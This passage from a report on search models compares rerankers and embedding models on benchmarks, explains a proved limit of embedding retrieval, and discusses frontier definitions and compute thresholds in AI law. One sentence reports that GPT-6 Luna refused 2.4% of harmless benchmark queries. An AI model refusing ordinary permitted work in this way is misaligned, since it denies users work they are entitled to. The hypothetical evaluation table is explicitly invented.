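| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Rerank | Reranker | 8.4 billion | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.205 | $2.80 |
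| Alibaba Qwen3 Reranker | Reranker | 8.2 billion | 0.522 | 0.542 | 0.204 | $12.48 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | Decision model | Undisclosed | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.250 | $4.66 |
| BAAI bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Reranker | 568 million | 0.471 | 0.493 | 0.127 | $0.60 |
| MiniLM-L6 | Reranker | 23 million | 0.422 | 0.471 | 0.121 | No list price |
| No reranking | – | – | 0.426 | 0.438 | 0.137 | – |

NVIDIA's reranker was the best of all 31 set-ups on BEIR, so it has a good claim to be at the frontier of ordinary search, but it came 23rd on BRIGHT. The two smallest rerankers gave worse results on BRIGHT than no reranking. MiniLM-L6 does much better at web search, scoring 0.701, because its training data came from the same source as the test.

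In both studies, specialised rerankers are excellent at recognising ordinary relevance but fall behind broader models when they have to work out why a document matters. Gruber also cites a preprint that built both types of model from the same base models. The dedicated rerankers did clearly better at up to nine billion parameters, but the two types tied at 27 billion.

Some of the gaps have other causes. GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4% of the queries, and each refusal scored zero, although the queries came from harmless public benchmarks. When the systems could read only the first 1,024 tokens of each long German document, they all did worse than a good first search, because the answer was often further down.

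Larger models do not always cost more. Perplexity's decision model is three times as large as Alibaba's reranker but cost a tenth as much through the service Gruber used, although another host charged a quarter as much for the Alibaba model. The saving from specialised models is clearer when they are compared with general models that write out their answers. Gruber cites an earlier experiment in which reranking with GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per query, more than a hundred times the price of Cohere's reranker. GPT-4 is old and expensive by current standards, so the gap is probably smaller today.

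Speed follows a similar pattern. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that Jev, the first decision model, was about as accurate as GPT-4o-mini while being up to 28 times faster and 80% cheaper. The hosted rerankers in Gruber's study typically took between 0.4 and 2 seconds per query, measured from one computer in Europe. GPT-6 Luna took 0.42 seconds, so dedicated rerankers are no longer the only fast option.

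Much of the computation a general model uses goes into writing text. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) tested one language model on web search in two ways. The model scored 0.654 when it judged each document with a yes or no, and 0.561 when it wrote out a ranking of several documents at a time, which took about eight times as much computation.

### A proved limit on embedding models

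Even the best embedding model has a weakness that more training cannot remove. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that, for any vector length, a large enough collection contains combinations of documents that no query can reliably return together as the top results.

For example, if each vector has two numbers, four documents can be placed around a circle in the order A, B, C, D, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. A query is also a point on the circle, and the search returns the two documents nearest to it. Some queries return A and B, and others return B and C, but no query returns A and C, because B or D is always nearer to the query than one of them. With three numbers per vector, the documents can be placed on a sphere at the corners of a tetrahedron, and every pair has a query that returns it.

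More numbers therefore allow more combinations, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the size of the collection. Suppose there are n documents and each query has k relevant ones. For the system to handle every possible set of k documents, the vector length d must satisfy

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

Here C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents, and 2γ is the smallest allowed gap in similarity between a relevant document and an irrelevant one. Some gap is necessary because real vectors contain noise and rounding errors.

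The proof starts with two queries that should return different sets of documents. Some document i belongs only to the first set and some document j only to the second, so the first query must score i above j by at least 2γ, and the second must do the opposite. This is possible only if the two query vectors are at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the query vectors don't overlap. All of these balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d of them. There is at least one ball for each set of documents, which gives the formula.

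With γ = 0.1, the minimum vector lengths are:

| Documents in the collection | 2 relevant per query | 100 relevant per query | 1,000 relevant per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 10 million | 14 | 521 | 4,257 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 809 | 7,137 |

EmbeddingGemma 2 produces 768 numbers per text and Nemotron 3 Embed produces 4,096, which are too few for either model to retrieve every possible set of 1,000 documents from a collection of ten million. For queries with only two relevant documents, the proved minimum is far below what both models produce, so it does not rule out either one.

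Practical limits are stricter. Weller and colleagues removed the language model and adjusted the vectors directly until every pair of documents had a query that returned it. With 100 documents, this took more than 18 numbers per vector, while the formula requires only four. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that 768 numbers per vector would be enough for all pairs from about 1.7 million documents, and 4,096 for about 250 million. These estimates go far beyond the cases tested, but they suggest that even ideal vectors could not return every pair at the scale of the web.

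The team then built a dataset called LIMIT to test real models. Its 50,000 documents list what fictional people like, such as "Jon likes apples", and its 1,000 queries are questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each query has exactly two correct answers. The queries cover almost every possible pair from a group of 46 people, which is an unusually high share.

Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100. On a smaller version of the dataset with only the 46 relevant documents, the best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the correct documents in the top two. BM25, a decades-old keyword-search formula, came close to a perfect score on the full dataset. Its advantage came from matching exact words, and its score on the small version fell by 89% when the researchers replaced the items in the documents with synonyms.

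LIMIT is weaker evidence for the theorem than it first appears. Vectors that were adjusted directly, rather than produced by a model, could solve the small version with only 12 numbers each, but models whose vectors have more than a thousand numbers failed. The theorem can't explain that failure, and Weller and colleagues suspect that the models have other weaknesses. Training a model on similar examples barely helped, so unfamiliar subject matter doesn't seem to be the cause either.

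The proved limit doesn't apply to rerankers, because they read the query and the document together instead of comparing two stored vectors. Weller and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once, and it answered every query correctly. But it is a large general-purpose model, so this result doesn't show that a small reranker would do as well. On the full dataset, an embedding model selecting candidates for a reranker would also leave out most of the correct documents.

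### What a first place shows

The claim that a model is at the frontier of retrieval can be true and useful. A company choosing a search model should care more about nDCG on documents like its own than about training compute or writing ability. But retrieval scores don't measure how well the model would do at other tasks or how dangerous it is.

Problems arise when people switch between senses of "frontier" mid-argument. In October 2025, Elastic (2025) announced to investors that it had bought Jina AI, "a Leader in Frontier Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Search". Jina AI's products were embedding models, rerankers and small language models. The description is defensible as a claim about search, but shortening it to "a leader in frontier models" makes Jina AI sound like a rival to OpenAI or Anthropic.

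A government could make this mistake with more serious consequences if it cited a local company's first place on MTEB as proof that the country can build frontier AI and doesn't need access to foreign models. It would be wrong about what the company can do, because an embedding model can't write software or analyse intelligence reports. It might also be wrong about the country's independence, because a company can win by skilfully adapting a foreign model, which doesn't show that it could have trained the original. Jina AI built its 2026 model on one of Alibaba's language models and distilled it from one of Alibaba's embedding models. NVIDIA adapted Nemotron 3 Embed from a language model made by the French company Mistral.

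The confusion can also distort safety rules. A legislator who took the advertising literally might require a reranker's developer to test whether it could help someone make biological weapons. A lobbyist could cite the same reranker as a harmless "frontier model" to argue that all frontier regulation is excessive. Both would be mistaken, because the rules concern general or dangerous capabilities, while the reranker is advertised as frontier only for search.

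Naming the task, the benchmark and the date would prevent most of this. Oldridge's abstract for the Nemotron models does so, limiting one claim to "single-vector retrieval models" and giving the date when the rankings were correct.

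## How much does a retriever add to a system built on a large model?

Companies usually connect an embedding model or a reranker to a large language model, and the combination can answer questions that neither could answer alone. If a better retriever greatly increases what such a system can do, it may supply frontier capability even though it only finds documents. Researchers can measure the increase by keeping the language model the same and changing the retriever.

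### Swapping the retriever

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for testing search agents with different retrievers. Search agents are language models that send queries to a search tool, read the results and choose what to look up next. The questions come from OpenAI's BrowseComp and ask for obscure facts, such as the name of a person who matches five separate clues. Agents usually answer them on the live web, where pages change and outsiders can't replace the search engine's retriever.

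BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection instead. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking these pages, and 830 of the original 1,266 questions remained. To make the search harder, the team split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for them and added the results as distractors. The collection has 100,195 documents, of which about six contain evidence for an average question.

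Each agent had one search tool, which returned the first 512 tokens of the five top-ranked documents. The tool used either BM25, an old keyword-ranking formula, or Alibaba's eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model.

| Language model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with embedding model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 20.6 |
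| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |

The embedding model helped every agent, but Qwen3-32B gained little because it searched less than once per question on average.

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the documents with evidence, so that it didn't have to search. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, far more than GPT-5 did with either search tool. But GPT-4.1 also didn't have to decide what to search for, which is normally the language model's job, so the result may not show that retrieval matters more than the language model.

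Much of what looks like good retrieval comes from a language model that writes good queries. Given the whole question as a single query, the embedding model ranked 48% of the evidence documents in its top 100. GPT-5 made about 22 searches with the same embedding model, and these returned at most about 109 documents but included 79% of the evidence. With BM25, the share rose from 5% for a single query to 62% for GPT-5's searches.

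### How much comes from each part

A two-by-two comparison can divide the credit. It pairs a weaker and a stronger language model with a basic and a better retriever:

| | BM25 | Embedding model | Gain from the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 20.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 |
| Gain from the language model | 41.3 | 34.7 | |

The average gain is (20.8 + 14.2) / 2 = 17.5 points from the retriever and (41.3 + 34.7) / 2 = 38.0 points from the language model. These add up to the 55.5-point difference between the worst combination and the best, so the language model accounts for about two thirds of the improvement and the retriever for about one third.

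The interaction is the retriever's gain with the stronger model minus its gain with the weaker one, or 14.2 − 20.8 = −6.6 points. It would be zero if the retriever and the model contributed independently. GPT-5 may partly make up for a poor retriever by trying more queries, which would explain the negative figure. But with 830 questions, chance alone could move the interaction by about six points either way, so the evidence for it is weak. The result also depends on how the gain is measured. The embedding model eliminated 24% of GPT-4.1's wrong answers and 32% of GPT-5's, so the stronger model benefited more by that measure.

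Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on the same benchmark in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*. They mainly studied when deleting old search results from an agent's working text helps, but they also ran every agent without deletions, and the figures here come from those runs. Their best retriever was AgentIR-4B, a four-billion-parameter embedding model for search agents that uses the agent's written reasoning as well as its query.

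| | BM25 | AgentIR-4B | Gain from the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23.6% | 48.1% | 24.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 45.5% | 72.5% | 27.0 |
| Gain from the language model | 21.9 | 24.4 | |

This time the retriever accounts for slightly more than half of the gain, adding about 26 points on average, compared with 23 for the larger agent. The interaction between the two is +2.5, too small to distinguish from chance. The small agent with the good retriever beat the larger agent with keyword search.

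Retrieval's share of the credit therefore depends on which language models are compared. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are much further apart than the two Qwen models, so the retriever accounts for a smaller share in the GPT comparison. Choosing two similar language models can make a retriever look more important.

### Keyword search with better settings

The choice of basic retriever matters too. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) suspected that earlier tests had used BM25 badly, and built a search agent called Pi-Serini to check.

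BM25's two main settings are k₁, which controls how much repeated mentions of a word count, and b, which controls how strongly the formula corrects for a document's length. With the usual k₁ of 0.9, ten mentions in a document of average length count about 1.7 times as much as one. Hsu and colleagues raised k₁ to 25, which makes ten mentions count 7.4 times as much as one, and applied the full length correction. On a sample of 100 questions, changing these two settings raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%.

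On the full benchmark, GPT-5 with Pi-Serini's keyword search got 74.6% right. The original GPT-5 agent with the Qwen3 embedding model got 73.0% when the team regraded its answers with a different judge. Pi-Serini could also page through up to 1,000 results and open whole documents, so the retriever wasn't the only difference. Still, poor BM25 settings probably account for some of the 14 points that the embedding model gained in 2025. With GPT-5.5, Pi-Serini reached 83.1%.

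Some agents work without a retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the files with ordinary command-line tools such as grep, which finds exact pieces of text. This command-line agent scored 80.0%, against 69.0% for the same language model with the Qwen3 embedding model, and the test cost $1,016 instead of $1,440. On 142 of the 176 questions that only the command-line agent got right, the agent with the embedding model had found at least one document containing the answer but failed to use it.

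But the command-line method becomes much less accurate as the collection grows. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to about 200,000 documents, accuracy on a sample of questions fell by 13.6 points, and at 400,000 it was down to 37.5%. An agent can't search raw files when a collection is close to the size of the web, so it needs an index, though a keyword index may be enough.

Other researchers have found keyword search hard to beat. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), a comparison of five retrievers, well-configured BM25 did better than neural models in most cases. *SAGE* (2026) reports that BM25 consistently beat embedding models built on language models when agents searched scientific papers. It also gives a reason BrowseComp-Plus may favour embeddings. The Qwen3 model encoded only the first 4,096 tokens of each document, while BM25 indexed everything. If the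 answer tends to come early, leaving out the rest removes distracting text.

### Adding a reranker or a small searcher

Rerankers have a better record in these experiments. *Revisiting Text Ranking* found that they raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches. In *AgentIR* (2026), which introduced the embedding model of that name, one search agent scored 34.0% with BM25 and 55.7% with a Qwen3 embedding model followed by a language model acting as reranker. That test introduced the embedding model and the reranker together, so it doesn't show how much the reranker contributed.

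Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating it in *CORE*. Their agent ran on Tongyi DeepResearch, a language model with 30 billion parameters that specialises in search. With embedding search alone, it answered 62.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. The team then added a type of reranker that keeps a vector for every token and scores a passage p for a query q by

score(q, p) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (hᵢ · vⱼ)

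Here hᵢ is the vector of the i-th token in the query and vⱼ is the vector of the j-th token in the passage. For each query token, the formula takes the score of the closest match in the passage, then adds up these scores. The system can also use the scores to find the part of the passage that matches best and return a short extract instead of the whole passage.

Better ranking and shorter extracts together raised accuracy by 8.2 points, to 70.8%. Software that hid repeated extracts and let the agent read more text around earlier results added a further 9.3 points without an additional model.

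With GPT-5.4, the full system scored 94.9%, while the better of two rival systems scored 91.5% using the same embedding model and no reranker. Scores this high leave little room for improvement. The gap was wider on a collection of 553 million documents, 68.4% to 56.1%, but that test had only 57 questions, so the difference was seven correct answers (39 against 32).

Small models can also take over more of the searching. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) divided the work between a planner, which breaks a question into parts, and searchers, which write queries, read the documents and report back. With the retriever unchanged, a larger planner raised accuracy by about 11 points across five sets of questions, while a larger searcher raised it by only about 2.6.

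They then trained a searcher with 1.7 billion parameters on examples from a much stronger model. Small models could already handle questions that needed only one search, so the team picked examples that would train the searcher to detect a failed search and try again. They reran the stronger model with a limit of one search and kept a two-search example only if the limited run failed. The searcher matched a frontier model in the same role while using 37% fewer tokens. It is a small language model, not a reranker, but the result suggests that once a good planner has broken up the problem, finding the information for each part doesn't require a frontier model.

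### Converting the gain into training compute

A gain in accuracy is hard to compare with a compute threshold. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C and then adds a search tool. If a model without the tool would need compute C′ to perform as well, then

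compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A value of 5 means that the tool is worth as much on that test as five times the training compute.

Their main example of retrieval was RETRO, a method from 2021. It uses an embedding model to find stored passages similar to the text so far, which the language model then uses to predict the next words. On one dataset, a language model with 172 million parameters and retrieval made better predictions than one with 7.5 billion parameters and no retrieval. Both had trained on the same number of tokens, so training compute was proportional to parameters, and retrieval helped at least as much as multiplying that compute by 43. On another dataset this gain was 8 or 17, depending on the model's size. On two more it was close to 1, meaning almost no improvement. Adding retrieval took less than 3.3% of the original training compute.

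Those figures are now mostly of historical interest. The models were tiny by today's standards, and Davidson and colleagues warned that the gain can change with scale. RETRO was tested on predicting the next word, while today's agents plan their own searches over dozens of steps. The figures also compare retrieval with no retrieval, so they don't show how much a better retriever adds over a worse one.

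Expressing a retriever's contribution as a multiple of training compute can mislead. GPT-5 gained 14 points of accuracy from the embedding model. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points, that gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(14/20), or about 5. If each tenfold increase adds only 5 points, the factor is 10^(14/5), or about 630. The retriever is equally useful in both cases, and the larger factor only reflects how poorly extra training teaches obscure facts. Where no amount of training would help, the gain has no meaningful compute equivalent.

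Comparing the two Qwen agents doesn't give a modern estimate either. Qwen3.6-35B has almost nine times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-4B, but it uses only about three billion of them for each token, so its size is a poor guide to how much more compute it took to train.

### Real capability or a replaceable part

One reading of these experiments is that the retriever adds capability, so evaluators should test the whole system. GPT-4.1's score more than doubled with a better retriever, and a safety test that left the retriever out would have missed that gain. Davidson and colleagues advise evaluators to use the best enhancements available and to treat the results as a lower bound, because someone may find better ones later. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw conclusions about overall risk from one component in isolation.

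That is good advice about testing, but it doesn't make the retriever a frontier model. The experiments show that the system needs a retriever, and a system can need components that aren't frontier AI.

The opposite reading is that a cheap, widely available and easily replaced part can't be what makes a system frontier. On this view, the right comparison is with the best substitute, not with having no retriever. If S(M, R) is the score of language model M with retriever R, and R* is the best substitute that anyone could easily get, then

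contribution of R = S(M, R) − S(M, R*)

The choice of comparison changes the answer completely:

| Change | Language model | Accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search to AgentIR-4B | Tongyi DeepResearch | 4.6% to 62.6% | 58.0 |
| BM25 to Qwen3 embedding model | GPT-5 | 55.9% to 70.1% | 14.2 |
| Pi-Serini's keyword search to the Qwen3 agent | GPT-5 | 74.6% to 73.0% | −1.6 |
| Qwen3 embedding model to AgentIR-4B | Qwen3.6-35B | 55.9% to 72.5% | 16.6 |

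An embedding model looks indispensable when the alternative is no search (top row), but worthless when the alternative is well-tuned keyword search (third row). AgentIR-4B has a stronger claim to being frontier than the Qwen3 model, since it did much better at half the size. But Vuong and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm also used it, so it isn't hard to obtain.

*Project Greenhouse* (2026), a plan for a fully open search system, fits this reading. It expects early versions to be hybrids in which a proprietary frontier model coordinates the work and open models do the searching. The system's developers don't expect to be able to replace the coordinator at first without losing quality.

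A defender of the retriever could fairly object that language models are replaceable too. GPT-5 scored 70.1% with the Qwen3 embedding model in 2025, and within a year DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which anyone can download, scored 80.5% in Zhang and colleagues' tests, though the set-ups differ. If being replaceable rules out frontier status, every frontier model eventually loses it. But a substitute for the best language model may take months to appear and cost a lot to train, whereas a company can usually switch retrievers the same day. If someone built a retriever that nobody could match, the argument from replaceability would fail while the lead lasted.

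For ordinary search models, how easily they can be replaced is the better guide to whether they count as frontier. Being easy to replace is, if anything, a reason to include them in safety tests. If anyone can add a good retriever to a language model, evaluators should assume that people who want to misuse the model will do so. Evaluators can therefore test the system the same way under either reading, even though the two readings conflict over what to call the retriever.

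### A test that could decide

BrowseComp-Plus can't show whether a retriever ever supplies a dangerous capability, because its questions are harmless and its scores are averages. An improvement of a few points on a retrieval benchmark might also matter more in a long project. If a task needs ten separate facts and the system finds each one 90% of the time, it finds all ten only 35% of the time. At 98% per fact, it finds all ten 82% of the time. This calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that the system can't retry, so it probably overstates the effect.

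Better evidence would come from a hazardous task that a system could complete only with one particular retriever. Evaluators could run the task under secure conditions with the same language model, documents and time limit, and change only the search tool. The invented results below, each out of 20 attempts, show three possible outcomes:

| Search tool | Only this retriever works | Any retriever works | No retriever works |
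|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Well-tuned keyword search | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Free embedding model | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| The retriever under test | 15 | 17 | 0 |
| The right documents, supplied by hand | 18 | 18 | 1 |

If the system works only with the retriever under test, that retriever supplies something an attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere, and there would be a good case for treating it as a dangerous component. If the system works with any retriever, restricting one product would achieve nothing, and access to the documents matters more. If the system fails even with the right documents, the language model is the limiting factor.

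The evaluators would need a large collection, because methods that work on 100,000 documents can fail on 400,000. They would also have to repeat the test with a much longer time limit, because a week of keyword searches might turn up what the better retriever finds in an hour. In that case, the retriever would save the attacker time without making anything new possible.

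## Does small size still mean low capability?

Search models can add a lot to a larger system while staying small. Small language models can now do much more on their own than they used to, so it is no longer safe to assume that a general-purpose model with few parameters or little training compute can't be very capable. This weakens a common argument for leaving rerankers out of frontier rules, which relies on that assumption.

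### Getting more ability from less training

Better design can reduce training compute. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sets of parameters but use only some of them for each token. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) describes one with 36 billion parameters that uses about four billion at a time. It performs nearly as well as a conventional 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. Because training compute depends on the number of parameters in use, the mixture of experts needed only about a seventh as much.

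Distillation saves compute by letting a small "student" model learn from a stronger "teacher". In ordinary training, a language model sees only the word that actually came next in a text. A teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word, and the developer trains the student to reduce

loss = −Σ p_teacher(w) × log p_student(w)

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. Suppose a sentence begins "The dog chased the" and the original text continues with "cat". A teacher might give "cat" 50%, "ball" 30% and "cloud" almost nothing, so the student learns about several words from one example. A developer who can't see the teacher's probabilities can train the student on text that the teacher has written. The developers of Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, did this with text from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

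Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that a developer who reuses a model in this way needs up to ten times less compute for the same capability. The tenfold figure looks generous, because it is based partly on how much smaller student models are than their teachers, and a smaller student isn't necessarily as good. In the one experiment they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, or 2.5 times less.

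A student model can also outperform its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an experiment in which existing AI agents helped to train a new one. The new agent needed only about a tenth as many steps to match an agent trained from scratch, and its final performance was 42% better.

Developers can also continue training an existing model. Fine-tuning usually changes how a model uses its abilities without adding general ones, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the point at which it becomes disguised retraining. They used a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. A 2% fall is about the smallest that researchers can reliably detect, and it requires multiplying compute by

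0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or adding about 14.4%. They rounded this up and proposed that regulators count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The rule would exempt routine adjustments, but it would also miss some large improvements, probably including the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o1. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved some results for 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

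The last route needs no extra training. A developer can have a model reason for longer, or produce many answers and pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. At 10^14 FLOP per request, it might perform like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold.

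That makes each answer a thousand times more expensive, so a company with millions of users may prefer to train a better model. The cost matters less to someone who needs only a few very good answers. The benefit also levels off for most tasks, although it does so later in mathematics and programming.

### How far small models trail the leaders

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Such a card is a rough guide to what people can run at home.

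More recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size, so they say less about small ones:

| Models | Size limit | Lag behind the best |
|---|---|---|
| Open models on one gaming card, 2025 | The card's memory | 6–12 months |
| Best open-weight models, early 2026 | None | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model on cybersecurity tests, October 2026 | None | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | None | 93 days |
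| Amazon's Ergo, December 2026 | None | 177 days |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives the four-month figure, and a later issue by Mantell and Stewart (2026) gives the cybersecurity figure. Raschka (2026) calculated the last two in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

Open-weight models aren't necessarily small. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even models that fit on a gaming graphics card can have more than ten billion parameters, the limit for "small" here. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes when each parameter is compressed to half a byte.

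Prices have fallen quickly too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question, or 1/725 of the cost.

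This doesn't show that Luna is small, because prices also fall when chips improve, companies compete harder, or investors cover a company's losses. In *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues tried to remove the effects of hardware and competition, and estimated that efficiency alone improves 3- to 10-fold a year. Gruber's comparison of rerankers showed that price is a poor guide to size among search models too.

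Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B is a better example because its size is known. In July 2026, Kimi K3 scored 57 on a broad index of general ability, about level with GPT-5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026). Qwen3.8 27B, released a month later with about a hundredth as many parameters, scored 52 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). The index may have changed a little between the two tests, but the result is still striking for a model that fits on a gaming graphics card.

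### Where small models still fall short

Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5 of its index, which includes newer and harder tests. Qwen3.8 27B scores only 20 on it:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in use per token | Score, version 5 | Tokens written per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 30 billion | 6 | – |
| MiniCPM5 | 15 billion | 2.8 billion | 11 | 84,000 |
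| K2 Horizon MoVA | 36 billion | 4 billion | 14 | 96,000 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 | 110,000 |
| Nanbeige4.3 | 33 billion | 33 billion | 20 | 158,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 31 | 99,000 |

All the models with known sizes have more than ten billion total parameters. But Artificial Analysis' article on MiniCPM5 (2026) places that model on the Pareto frontier for total parameters, so the open models in its comparison with up to ten billion parameters scored below about 11. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which isn't Google's strongest model, scored 31.

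The tests also show small models' weaknesses. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Qwen3.8 27B got 15% on a hard programming test, 15% on expert-level questions and 17% on a test of factual knowledge. Inkling 2 Small got 25%, 29% and 34% on the same tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

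A good retriever can supply some of the facts a model lacks, as the BrowseComp-Plus experiments showed. But it doesn't help much when the model has the right documents and can't reason well enough to use them.

Small models also tend to generate a lot of text before they answer. MiniCPM5 produces 84,000 tokens per task, so part of its score comes from computation done while answering, which training compute totals don't include.

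Benchmark scores may overstate what small models can do. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer than 6 to 12 months. *How far behind are open models?* found similar evidence for open models in general, which trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

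Models with similar overall scores can also differ widely on office work. Nanbeige4.3 and Qwen3.8 27B both score 20 overall, but their Elo ratings on a test of realistic office tasks are 1162 and 1391. On the usual Elo scale, that 229-point gap means people would prefer Qwen's work about 79% of the time.

In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports that it tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two at the top of its capability index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. If the leading models' scores overstate how useful they are, then matching an old leader's score is even weaker evidence that a small model is useful.

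Whether small models count as "frontier" depends on the definition. If the word means close to today's best models, general models of up to ten billion parameters are still clearly outside. If it means having a fixed level of dangerous capability, small size is only temporarily reassuring, because an ability that appears in the largest models this year may appear next year in a model that runs on a gaming card, and it will be just as dangerous.

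### What the law counts

The laws treat these ways of saving compute unevenly. Better designs lower the total directly, and nobody adjusts for that. The other techniques fare as follows:

| Technique | Saving in training compute (Pistillo and Villalobos) | In the EU total? | In California's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Varies | Yes | Yes |
| Adding new parameters to a trained model | 20–76% | Probably | Probably |
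| Distillation | Up to 10 times | Not the teacher's training | Not the teacher's training |
| More computation per answer | About 100 times | No | No |

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU's AI Act, President Biden's revoked order and Britain's emerging code of practice, and found that none of them counts the computation a model uses to answer. California's SB 53 doesn't either, since it counts only the computation used to train the model and later change it. Ansari regards training thresholds as a useful first screen but also wants controls on how people run models.

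The paper reviews twenty such controls, including monitoring what a model does and verifying which model a company is running. Fifteen could use technology already in commercial products. But the controls work mainly when the company running the model cooperates, and the ratings don't cover people who run models on their own hardware, which is easiest with small models.

New York came closest to a rule on distillation with the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. The act covered the largest models and models distilled from them. The law firm Jones Walker describes distillation under the act as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar capabilities". The act covered a distilled model only if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million, according to another firm, Alston & Bird.

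Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". She didn't single out distillation in that complaint. But the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 copied California's definition, which has no distillation clause, so New York's was removed, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

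The original clause was aimed at large models distilled from even larger ones, and would have covered few small models anyway. Pistillo and Villalobos put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at around $100 million, so $5 million would buy about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is three times the compute used to train Alibaba's largest embedding model, including its base model.

### Should the teacher's compute count?

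Pistillo and Villalobos make two proposals. One is to regulate any student model whose teacher was above the training compute threshold, however little compute the student took to train. The other is to lower the threshold tenfold for models made by distillation or similar methods, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

Both proposals would close a gap for general-purpose models, but they would also cover search models. Microsoft used GPT-5 to generate training texts for its Harrier embedding models. If GPT-5 is above the threshold, the first proposal would apply even to the smallest Harrier, which has 270 million parameters. Under the second, Alibaba's largest embedding model, at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would be over the European line because another Qwen3 model generated part of its training data. A legislator who adopted either proposal would need to keep the requirement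 that a model be general-purpose, because only that requirement could exclude these models.

Tracing a model's teacher is harder than counting operations. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student below the threshold. A regulator would discover this only by checking the models the developer keeps for internal use.

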